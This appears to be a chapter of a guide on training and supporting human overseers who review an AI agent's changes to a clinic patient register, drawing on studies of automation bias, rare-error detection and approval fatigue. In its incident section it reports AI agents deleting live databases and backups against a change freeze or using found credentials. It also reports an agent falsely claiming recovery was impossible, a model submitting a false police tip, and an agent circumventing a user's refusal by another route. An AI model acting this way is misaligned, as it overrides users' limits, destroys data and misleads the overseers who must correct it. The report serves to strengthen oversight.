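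The type of training seems to matter more than the amount. Telling people that a machine can fail has had little visible effect, while having them experience a failure has had a large effect on how they handle failures of the same kind. We don't know how long this effect lasts beyond an afternoon.

### Practice with a coding agent

The experiment closest to an overseer's work is in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In it, 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills asked an AI agent to write six short pieces of code. The researchers controlled what the agent produced. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a silent error, one that triggers no warning and passes the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions made clear that passing the checks did not guarantee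 correct code.

Each person did three tasks, one of each kind, saw the results, and then did three more. People fixed 27.8% of silent errors in the first round (10 of 36) and 51.4% in the second (18 of 35).

The rise came with better checking rather than more people checking. In one task, the code had to calculate what a customer owed, but the agent had left out refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose this mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked how far people got in each task that contained a silent error.

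| Step reached | First round, 36 tasks | Second round, 35 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the error | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by this or another route | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone checked something in both rounds. People improved most clearly at recognising the error once they had evidence of it. Four of the 15 who produced revealing evidence in the first round failed to recognise the error, compared with one of 20 in the second. The increases at the two steps before recognition were not statistically significant.

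Reviewing a register involves the same sequence of steps. An overseer can check the merged Berg file by rereading it, but this won't reveal the error. Opening the two registration forms will, if the overseer notices that the addresses differ. A trainer who knows at which step a trainee stopped can give much more useful feedback than "you missed this one".

The study had no group that did both rounds without seeing results in between, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from feedback. Some or all of it may have come from getting used to the software and the tasks. The order of the task sets varied between participants, which rules out an easier second set as the main explanation, but not practice in general. Participants also learned from their results that the exercise contained traps. One said afterwards that failing a task after feeling sure of all three had made them suspect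 a trap and check more thoroughly. Such suspicion works well in an experiment of six tasks but may fade over six months. The comparison also counts only silent errors, so it doesn't show whether participants became more suspicious of correct code.

Feedback did not make people better at judging their own work. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where people left a silent error unfixed, they rated their confidence in their work four or five out of five. Average confidence on tasks with a silent error barely changed after people saw their results, from 4.17 to 4.09. A trainee's confidence is therefore a poor reason to skip a test. Asking whether they checked a change more thoroughly than usual would be more informative. Among 16 people who fixed one silent error and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was almost a point higher for the error they fixed. Time spent was also a better guide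 than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the errors they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed.

Skill in the underlying work helped. Beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is one more reason to choose overseers for their knowledge of the register.

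People fixed 12 of the 24 silent errors (50%) that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This seems to contradict the Berlin result, in which the effect of one failure lasted through 20 correct diagnoses.

One possible reason is that the Berlin students met the same kind of failure twice, while the programmers met a visible failure first and then a silent one. Fixing a failed check may teach people to correct what the check reports without teaching them to find errors that pass. The result may also be due to chance, since the 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Across all orders, people did no better on silent errors after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%). Until somebody repeats the experiment with more people, it seems sensible to assume that fixing errors the software has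 flagged is poor practice for finding errors it hasn't.

### Showing trainees how the agent swayed them

Since people can't easily tell when an AI system has misled them, a trainer has to show them. An exercise for medical students by Hayden and colleagues suggests how. Students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the AI, so the researchers could see in which direction it had moved each student. The students who had done worst on their own gained most from the AI. Hayden and colleagues suggest combining a lecture with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion, although their pilot did not compare this with other training.

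Overseers could do the same with some of the practice merges. The trainee would look at two files and say whether they belong to one person, then see the agent's proposal and decide again. If the trainee correctly doubted the Berg merge at first and then approved it, the trainer could show both answers side by side. This takes longer than an ordinary review, so a dozen cases may be enough.

Practice should also teach trainees where errors are likely, which may be hard. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that an earlier method for teaching people a model's failure patterns before they use it failed with language models. It proposes measuring such teaching by whether people can predict the model's errors, instead of by how well people and model perform together. A trainer could test this by showing a trainee ten changes without the evidence and asking which three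 they would open first.

### A practice set for the patient register

In the clinics' register, ten changes in 1,000 are wrong. If the practice copy had the same proportion of errors, a trainee would have to review 4,000 changes to meet 40 errors. At half a minute each, that would take more than 33 hours, most of it spent approving correct phone numbers. A set of 200 changes with 40 planted errors takes under seven hours, at about two minutes per change including feedback.

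The 40 errors could cover the eight kinds that agents make, in numbers that reflect harm and difficulty more than frequency.

| Planted error | Number | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong merge | 8 | It does the most harm and is the hardest to correct |
| Required step left out | 8 | Agents often leave out steps, and nothing on the screen draws attention to the gap |
| False report of success | 6 | The trainee has to start from the form and find that the register has no entry |
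| Right change on the wrong record | 5 | The new entry itself is correct |
| Invented or stale value | 4 | One look at the form usually exposes it |
| Outdated rule | 4 | The trainee has to know or look up the rule in force |
| Unrequested side change | 3 | The change log exposes it |
| Action beyond permission | 2 | Software can block most of these |

Fourteen of the 40, in the second and third rows, are errors of absence. They are the closest match to the missing alarms in Berlin, and a course built only from the agent's list of changes would leave many of them out. The practice copy therefore needs both the list of changes and a set of incoming forms, some with no matching entry.

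The other 160 changes are correct, and about 40 of them should look suspicious. For example, one patient has two insurance numbers because she changed insurer, and a father and daughter share a phone. Without such cases, trainees could score well by rejecting anything unusual, and at work they would then reject good merges.

The trainer can divide the set into five sessions of 40 changes, with 12, 5, 9, 4 and 10 errors. If every session had eight, trainees would soon start counting errors to tell when they had found them all. Early sessions should cover one or two kinds of error at a time, and later ones should mix them.

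When one in five practice changes contains an error, trainees come to expect errors. They may start live work with the threshold for objecting that suited the practice copy, object to far too many changes, and then relax once most of their objections turn out to be unfounded. The trainer should tell them that the live register has about one error in 100 changes and that the practice set has a much higher rate.

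A sixth session could be closer to real conditions, with 100 routine changes, two errors and no feedback until the end. One error should come late, after a long run of correct changes, because the coding study suggests people are weakest then. Nobody appears to have tested what proportion of errors works best for this sort of review, so the clinics would have to adjust the numbers as they go.

The same practice copy can serve for exercises in reversing a bad change, which need a separate set of cases.

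### The test and the first weeks of live work

A test should use cases the trainee has not seen and include enough errors to estimate the catch rate reliably. If a trainee catches 8 of 10 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If the trainee catches 32 of 40, it runs from about 64% to 91%. A compromise between precision and testing time might be 20 errors among 100 changes, which takes a little over three hours and could be split between two mornings.

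The test must also count false alarms. Suppose a trainee, Lena, takes one test before the practice and one after it, each with 20 wrong changes and 80 correct ones.

| | Wrong changes caught | Correct changes rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 10 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| After practice | 16 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 1.52 | −0.08 |

Lena's catch rate has risen from 50% to 80% because she has lowered her threshold, c, for rejecting changes. Her sensitivity, d', has not improved, and she now rejects a quarter of the correct changes, which a trainer who looked only at her catch rate would miss. She needs more practice in comparing files, particularly on correct changes that look suspicious. The study of simulated intensive care records and the coding study both measured improvement by errors found or fixed, so some of their gains could also come from lower thresholds.

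Lena's results for each kind of error also matter, because practice on one kind seems to help little with another. A trainee who catches every bad merge but never notices a missing entry should go back to the incoming forms, whatever the overall score.

Between practice and this final test, the trainee works beside an experienced overseer. Both review the same live changes without seeing each other's decisions, then compare them. At 100 changes a day, they would see about five errors a week, far too few to learn from. But the trainee does learn how the job differs from the practice copy. For example, forms go missing, a clinic doesn't answer the phone, or a doctor wants a merge done at once.

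When the two disagree, they should open the documents together, and the senior overseer should not win by default. Experience only partly protects people from wrong suggestions, and a long-serving overseer may have picked up some of the shortcuts the training is meant to prevent. If the documents do not settle the case, the change should wait.

Trainees who pass can review on their own, perhaps with a colleague rechecking a sample of their merges at first. Later, planted errors among live changes can show whether they have kept the skill.

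## Correcting the record

Rejecting a wrong merge before the software writes it leaves nothing to repair, whereas an overseer who finds it later has to work around everything people have since done with the merged file.

Correcting the record for the two Anna Bergs, whose files the agent merged on Monday morning, involves the laboratory's copy, Tuesday's prescription and Wednesday's blood pressure reading. Suppose the Anna at the northern clinic has the penicillin allergy, and the Anna at the southern clinic received the second-choice antibiotic. On Thursday morning a receptionist notices two home addresses in the merged file and calls the overseer.

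### Before changing anything

The overseer first stops the agent from writing to the records. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post for the cloud hosting company Railway, Abdelwahab observes that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Asking the agent to undo its own merge is therefore a bad first move. It may be enough to block merges and let the agent keep updating phone numbers, unless the same fault could affect those updates too.

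Meanwhile, somebody should phone both clinics. The repair may take all day, and until it is finished, a doctor could treat either woman based on the other's history. A warning at the top of the merged file will reach anyone the calls miss.

Next, the overseer saves a copy of the merged file and the change log as they are now. The merged file is wrong, but no older copy contains Tuesday's prescription or Wednesday's reading. MedicalDirector, in its clinic software guide *Dividing Merged Patient Records*, also tells administrators to make a fresh backup before they begin.

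The overseer can then look for other records affected by the same fault. Suppose the change log shows that the agent has ignored insurance numbers since an update ten working days ago. At 60 merges a day, it has made 600 merges, and rechecking them all at three minutes each would take 30 hours. If only 40 joined files with different insurance numbers, checking those would take two hours. The search should also include merges in which one file had no insurance number, because comparing the numbers would miss them.

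The change log does not show who only read the merged file. Finding those people requires an access log, if the register keeps one.

### Restoring a backup or reversing one merge

Restoring Monday morning's backup would separate the two Annas in one step, but it would also delete everything entered since then for every patient in the network. That includes all the entries made by staff and, at 1,000 changes a day, about 3,000 changes by the agent, of which some 2,970 were correct. The loss could be permanent. According to Replit's documentation, restoring a live database on its platform to an earlier moment replaces the current data, and customers can then go further back but not forward again.

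The alternative is to reverse only the merge, which health software calls an "unmerge". Entries made while the files were joined make this difficult. Health Samurai, which makes software for health records, notes that these entries have no pre-merge version to restore, and that the server cannot determine which patient a visit belonged to. Its documentation describes a preview that lists visits created since the merge, so that staff can reassign them by hand.

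Other software assigns the entries automatically. Sun Master Patient Index, a system that links patient records, assigns anything added while the files were merged to the file that was active at the time, and staff then have to verify the result (Oracle, *Working With the EDM for Sun Master Patient Index*). If the northern Anna's file was the active one, it would now contain the southern Anna's antibiotic.

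| Entry | After restoring Monday's backup | After an automatic reversal | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy | Northern Anna only | Northern Anna only | Northern Anna only |
| Tuesday's prescription | Gone | In the file that was active | Southern Anna, with a note that she does not have the allergy |
| Wednesday's blood pressure | Gone | In the file that was active | Whichever woman the nurse saw |
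| The laboratory's copy | Still merged | Still merged | Two separate files |
| Other patients' entries since Monday | Gone | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The prescription has to stay in the record even though the reason for it was wrong, because the southern Anna may have taken the drug. The change log gives the name of the nurse for the blood pressure reading, and the nurse's appointment list should show which Anna came in. If it is still unclear whose reading it is, it should stay visible and be marked as uncertain, because putting it in the likelier woman's file could create another error.

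Administrators can still use the old backup to look up the two original files. MedicalDirector's guide describes loading a backup from before the merge onto a separate computer, which leaves the live system untouched. The clinics would need to do this if the merge had deleted one of the files outright. Restoring the whole backup makes sense when most of the register is missing or corrupt, and even then somebody has to re-enter the later work from the copy saved on Thursday.

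### Copies, people and the reason

Reversing the merge in the register does not reverse it in the laboratory's copy. Magentus' *Unmerge two patient records*, a guide to a radiology system, warns that separating two patients there does not separate their scans in the image archive, which staff have to correct by hand. The overseer should ask the laboratory to separate its copy and then read the result. If the laboratory's system sends data back to the register, the old allergy could return overnight, so the overseer should check the file again on Friday.

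The doctor who prescribed the antibiotic needs to hear first, because the southern Anna may still be taking it. Anna needs to know too, because if the doctor told her on Tuesday that she is allergic to penicillin, she may well repeat it at her next hospital visit, even if the register has been corrected. At the University of Mississippi Medical Center, staff who separate two charts get a report of the remaining follow-up tasks for each patient. The clinics could keep a similar list and close the case only when every item has a name and a time beside it.

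Finally, the overseer records what went wrong, what evidence showed it and who decided on the repair. The register also needs a note that the two Annas are different people, or the agent may propose the same merge again. The agent should resume merging only after somebody has fixed the matching rule and tested it on the 40 doubtful cases in the practice copy.

Most public information about repairing mixed-up patient records comes from manuals like these, which describe what the software does. Measurements of how often staff put every entry back in the right place are hard to find. The clinics can't avoid the problem by never merging, because duplicate files are also dangerous. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* reports that duplicates make up about 5% to 10% of hospital records and that overwriting one patient's record with another's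 adds to the safety risk.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Undoing the Berg merge would have taken a few minutes on Monday morning. By Thursday it takes hours, and nobody can undo the doses that the southern Anna has already taken. Other actions are irreversible from the start. If the agent messages a patient to cancel an appointment, the clinic can apologise, but the patient may already have stayed at home. Devvret Rishi of the software company Rubrik told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside an organisation's own systems are harder to reverse. Deleting a backup is especially harmful because it removes a way to correct other mistakes.

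Reviewers can find such an error after the change but cannot undo it, so these actions need approval beforehand. Such actions are usually a small part of an agent's work. If the clinics' agent wrote 30 individual messages to patients a day, approving them at half a minute each would take 15 minutes.

Software can also make a final action reversible by delaying it. The clinics could hold outgoing messages for an hour, keep deleted files in a bin for a month, and send the laboratory only merges that an overseer has confirmed. CJ Combs, the consultant who worked with the cleaning company, added a second agent there that collects new records in a temporary store, where an employee can undo an overwrite. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical updates to a fixed script that also saves the original values in an "undo file".

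Overseers should learn to judge an action by where its effects go, because the name of a command can be misleading. Deleting a file matters little if it can be restored from a bin for a month, whereas pressing "send" or "submit" may be final.

### Three incidents

The customer in the Replit case was Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) reports that he was testing Replit's coding agent in July 2025 when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data.

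According to The Stack, Replit's introductory documentation already described the rollback feature and explained that it discards every change made after the chosen point. Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had "hallucinated" and that the company had since made it search the documentation before answering. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim. Overseers should look up recovery options in the manual or ask the supplier, ideally before they need them. An agent's false claim that repair is impossible can do more damage than the original mistake if it persuades people to start rebuilding by hand.

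In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of the company PocketOS along with its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, which hosted the database, explains that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found an access key on the user's computer and sent a deletion command directly to Railway's servers. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account.

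Someone who deleted the same database on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. The direct command had no such delay, and Railway's staff knew this. In *Postgres volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asked about data that had disappeared on 13 April. An employee replied that deletion by direct command was permanent and that the 48-hour period applied only to deletions on the website.

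PocketOS also heard at first that its data could not be recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, but Railway later restored it. Railway keeps separate disaster backups away from its main site. On 1 May, it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that direct commands now have the same 48-hour delay.

Overseers should ask which ways of making changes an undo feature covers. The clinics' register might let a clerk reverse a merge from the screen but offer no way to reverse merges the agent makes through its own connection. Someone should test this on the practice copy. At least one backup should also be out of the agent's reach, whatever credentials it finds.

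An undo period is useful only if somebody notices the error in time. A 48-hour period would have ended on Wednesday morning, a day before anyone questioned the Berg merge. Replit's default undo period for live databases is seven days, and customers on its larger plans can choose up to 28.

Neither would have been long enough in a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, falsely claiming that it might have information about a case. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

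According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), police found the false tip in their records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them about it. It had never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That was partly luck, since nobody has explained why the tip went to spam.

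The model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A clinic could easily leave the same gap by blocking deletions but letting its agent send referrals to outside hospitals. A hospital that receives a wrong referral has little reason to doubt it, so overseers need a log of everything the agent sends out and need to review it within days.

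### When correcting an error takes effort

If rejecting a merge means doing half a day of repairs, an overseer has a reason to find the merge acceptable. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a mild version of this pressure on 2,784 people in *Bias in the Loop*. Each participant checked ten emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI system, against tables from company reports. Half of the participants only had to flag wrong figures, while the other half also had to type in the right ones. The researchers scored the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

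People who had to supply the right figure objected less often, so they let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, attitudes to AI and time spent. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for objecting without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

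The extra work in this experiment was typing a single number. A repair like the Berg one takes hours, so the temptation to approve is presumably stronger, though we can't tell from this experiment by how much. The experiment also lasted only ten screens, and Beck and colleagues suspect that the extra work would have a larger effect as people tire. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference.

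Beck and colleagues suggest that where this effect is unwelcome, one group should judge the items and another should correct them. In the clinics, an overseer could object with one click, attach the two registration forms and pass the case to a colleague who handles repairs. That colleague should know the register's rules well. Participants in the experiment caught 82% of figures with wrong digits but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counted. A small clinic with one overseer could set aside a fixed hour for repairs, so that objections don't hold up the day's reviews.

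### Correcting what was right

Overseers also damage records by undoing changes that were right, for instance by splitting the correctly merged file of a patient who had changed insurer.

The hypothetical overseer Marta catches eight of the day's ten wrong changes and objects to 198 correct ones. If she put the old entry back every time she objected, the register would end the day with 200 wrong entries instead of ten. Jonas, who catches five errors and objects to 45 correct changes, would leave 50 wrong entries if he did the same. An objection should therefore lead to a second look at the evidence before anyone overwrites the entry.

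People may override a machine for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment on whether image concerns affect how people use AI advice. Participants in the treated group followed the advice 4.5 percentage points less often, and their performance fell by 2.7 points. They knew the advice was 85% accurate, but when they replaced it with their own answers, they were right only about 25% of the time. An overseer whose manager praises every correction could feel similar pressure to find something to correct.

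A wrong correction may last longer than an agent's error, because colleagues who see an overseer's name in the change log have less reason to check it. In every repair exercise, trainers should therefore count both the wrong entries that the trainee left in place and the correct entries that the trainee damaged.

### Recovery drills

In a recovery drill, staff practice a repair on a copy of the system before they have to make a real one. Published tests of such drills for shared records are hard to find, so the clinics would have to design and test their own.

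The Berg merge makes a good first exercise. The trainer loads the merged file into the practice copy with, say, 20 entries dated after the merge, 12 belonging to the northern Anna and eight to the southern one. Restoring the old backup loses all 20, while accepting an automatic reversal may leave eight in the wrong file. The trainer counts lost and misplaced entries, notes whether the trainee saved the merged file first, and asks the trainee who else needs to know. The trainer can play the nurse and the laboratory on the phone.

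Later drills can borrow from the three incidents. In one, the agent reports that a reversal is impossible, although the manual explains how to do one. In another, the undo period had ended the day before. A third includes a letter to an outside hospital that appears only in the log of sent messages. At least one case in five should be a correct merge that looks suspicious, where trainees should leave the file unchanged.

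The technical staff need practice as well. Every few months, an administrator could load the previous night's backup onto a separate computer while an overseer checks that a few patient files open properly and times the whole process. If it takes six hours, the clinics also need to practise seeing patients for that long without the register.

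## Why review weakens as the work goes on

An overseer can pass the test, do well in the recovery drills and still miss more wrong merges in the sixth month than in the first week. Attention falls during long monitoring, and errors are so rare that people stop expecting them. Repeated requests for approval can turn agreement into a habit, and there is often more to review than the day allows. A clerk in a clinic's back office may face all of these problems at once. Few experiments separate the causes cleanly, but they need different remedies. A break may restore attention, for example, but if 99 changes out of 100 are correct, the overseer may still not expect errors.

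### Attention during long monitoring

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often people's thoughts drifted while they searched for a target that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. As the title states, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. An overseer whose mind is wandering can open both Anna Berg files, look at two different addresses and not notice the difference.

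*Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2013) describes a simulation of camera surveillance in which people missed about 45% of the threats when only two appeared in two hours. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the long watch from the effect of the threats being rare.

### Rare errors

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. When the researchers mixed common and rare tools in one session, people missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the rarest.

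People doing real screening work also miss more targets when targets are rare. In one comparison, radiologists missed 30% of cancers when the images appeared in ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancers were common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items, 30 of them extremely rare.

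| Task | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among photographs | 7% (half of the images had one) | 30% (1% had one) |
| Cancers in mammograms | 12% (test with many cancers) | 30% (ordinary clinical work) |
| Illegal items in a game | 8% (items appearing more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items appearing less than 0.15% of the time) |

The last row covers the rarest errors in the register. Overseers may keep catching common errors, such as wrong phone numbers, and still miss a deleted allergy entry because they so seldom see one.

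People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner and partly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) report that, in eye-movement recordings, most misses occurred when people gave up before their eyes had reached the target. They also cite a 2007 finding by Wolfe and others that rarity shifted the criterion (c), the threshold for reporting a target, but left sensitivity (d') unchanged.

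Some of that shift is reasonable. Signal detection theory has a formula for the threshold that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest:

best c = ln[(correct changes ÷ wrong changes) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ d'

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Marta has a d' of 1.68 and a threshold of zero, and the agent gets ten changes in 1,000 wrong, so there are 99 correct changes for each wrong one. If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a needless second look, the part in square brackets equals 1, its logarithm is zero, and Marta's threshold is the best one. If a better agent makes only two errors in 1,000 changes, there are 499 correct changes for each wrong one, and the best threshold rises to about 0.96. If Marta adjusts to it, she catches 45% of the errors instead of 80%.

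The register is still better off. Marta now misses about one error a day instead of two, and her false alarms drop from 198 to about 36. But her review now removes only about one error a day, down from eight. Real overseers don't calculate a threshold, but they notice that nearly all of their objections are unfounded, and some will raise their threshold above the level the formula gives. According to the formula, the threshold can be kept down by making misses matter more to the overseer and by raising the share of wrong changes among those the overseer sees.

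Simpler remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises the 2007 work, in which Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. Searchers found more rare targets only when the researchers broke up long stretches of rare targets without feedback with short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they made searchers more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one.

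In 2013 researchers reported a similar test of 125 newly trained American airport screeners, done as part of their final evaluation. In the first three blocks of simulated bags, at most 5% contained a threat and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half contained one, and the screeners learned whether they had been right. They detected threats better there than in the first three. When threats became rare again in the last block, they still did better than at the start and flagged bags more readily. Some of that gain may have come from practice, and the test doesn't show whether it would have lasted until the next day.

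Single practice cases scattered through the work can help too. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people searching for a rare letter T among Ls missed it less often when the researchers mixed in extra trials with known targets and feedback. When people searched for two rare letters, T and O, the benefit for each depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials. The Berlin students had likewise learned to distrust only the function that had failed them.

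Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people often knew they had seen a rare target but had already pressed the usual key. Many misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, though misses were harder to eliminate in more difficult searches, such as X-ray images of luggage. A button that withdraws the last approval is easy to add, but it won't help an overseer who never opened a file needed to spot the error.

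Rarity can also make people more willing to object. In some experiments, people who judged items one at a time widened a category as examples of it became rarer, and began to include milder cases. An overseer who almost never sees a real error might start to reject abbreviated street names. Feedback seems to influence whether people become more or less willing to object, which is another reason to tell overseers how their objections turned out.

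### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit, formed after many requests, of approving them without reading. The largest set of figures on it comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless. An overseer who approved 99% of the changes to the clinics' register might be checking every change correctly or reading none of them. But the same Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans. The agent presents a plan once and gives the user something to disagree with, whereas it sends command requests by the dozen.

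Anthropic also had a research vendor study 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

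Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated checker the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a clerk responsible for real patients would presumably refuse more often. The decline within sessions is more informative because the stakes stayed the same throughout. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the hastier ones, and fatigue, as well as habit, could explain part of the drop.

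People approve an agent's work differently as they gain experience with it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures on Claude Code users. New users let the agent run without asking for approval throughout about 20% of sessions, and after roughly 750 sessions they did so in more than 40%. The share of the agent's steps that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, so that they no longer approve each step but intervene when something goes wrong.

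That may be true of many of them, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may also come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. Watching and interrupting also work better in programming, where a failed run is visible, than in a register, where a wrong merge looks the same as a correct one.

Users also approve requests because they are given too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports belong to both groups. Similarly, a request to "merge record 48213 into record 10977" would not show an overseer what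 was about to happen to the two Annas.

Refusing a request may not prevent the outcome either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the person could not tell whether it still respected the limit. If a reviewer rejects a merge, the clinics' agent might copy one Anna's details into the other's file, with much the same result.

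Hospitals had this problem before agents existed, with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and overdue tests. A 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites, found that clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more, particularly when alerts were repeated. Tired clinicians tend to dismiss warnings and tired users of agents tend to approve requests, which in both cases lets them get on with their work.

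### Volume, time pressure and tiredness

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the system graded badly, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

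People under time pressure seem to rely more on a machine, though it is less clear that they make more errors because of it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI estimates at least two weeks later. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted automation bias when an expert had been on the right side of a 25% cut-off that matters for genetic testing, but crossed to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

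This happened in 38 of 560 judgments (7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The 7% understates the danger of a wrong suggestion, because the 560 include all the images on which the AI was right. In these 38 cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such varied estimates, that difference could be due to chance. There is stronger statistical evidence that reliance on the AI rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate).

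The AI reduced the experts' average error both with and without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues also note that some earlier studies found people rely more on automation when time is short, while others found they rely less. A countdown also differs from the usual source of pressure in a laboratory or clinic, which is a full inbox.

Tiredness can even make people more careful. The Berlin psychologists had 32 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system once by day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. At the end of the second session, the diagnostic aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day followed it, but only one of the 16 who saw it at night did. The sleepy students had also checked more thoroughly, opening 97% of the readings they needed compared with 92% by day, and they took about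 three seconds longer over each diagnosis.

The tired students did respond more slowly on a side task, and those whose aid did most of the work had more trouble when they had to handle faults by hand again. The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and made up for it. The students had also been warned that the aid could fail, and they faced only six or seven faults in 40 minutes. Anthropic's testers grew less careful over a session of routine requests, and nobody had told them what to watch for. It is plausible that people can compensate for tiredness when they notice it and have little to do, but that they do not notice at all when they slip into habit. The student experiment covered only one night, so it does not justify using tired overseers.

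### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue, without testing the claim, that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight needs. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. An overseer who only approves rarely has to look for evidence, weigh it and reach a decision unaided. The overseer's judgment weakens and they rely on the agent more, which leaves them still less practice.

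Mitchell and colleagues add a second loop that runs through the agent's training. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well. A tired overseer approves fluent summaries and simplified plans, so training on those approvals could produce agents whose work is easier to skim and harder to judge, even if no developer intends it.

Much of the evidence they gather is about people using AI for tasks such as writing essays, or comes from users' own accounts of losing focus. Applying it to clerks who check a register is an extrapolation. They describe the training loop only as a possibility, and the clinics can weaken it by asking their supplier not to train on overseers' approvals, or to train only on those that a second person has checked.

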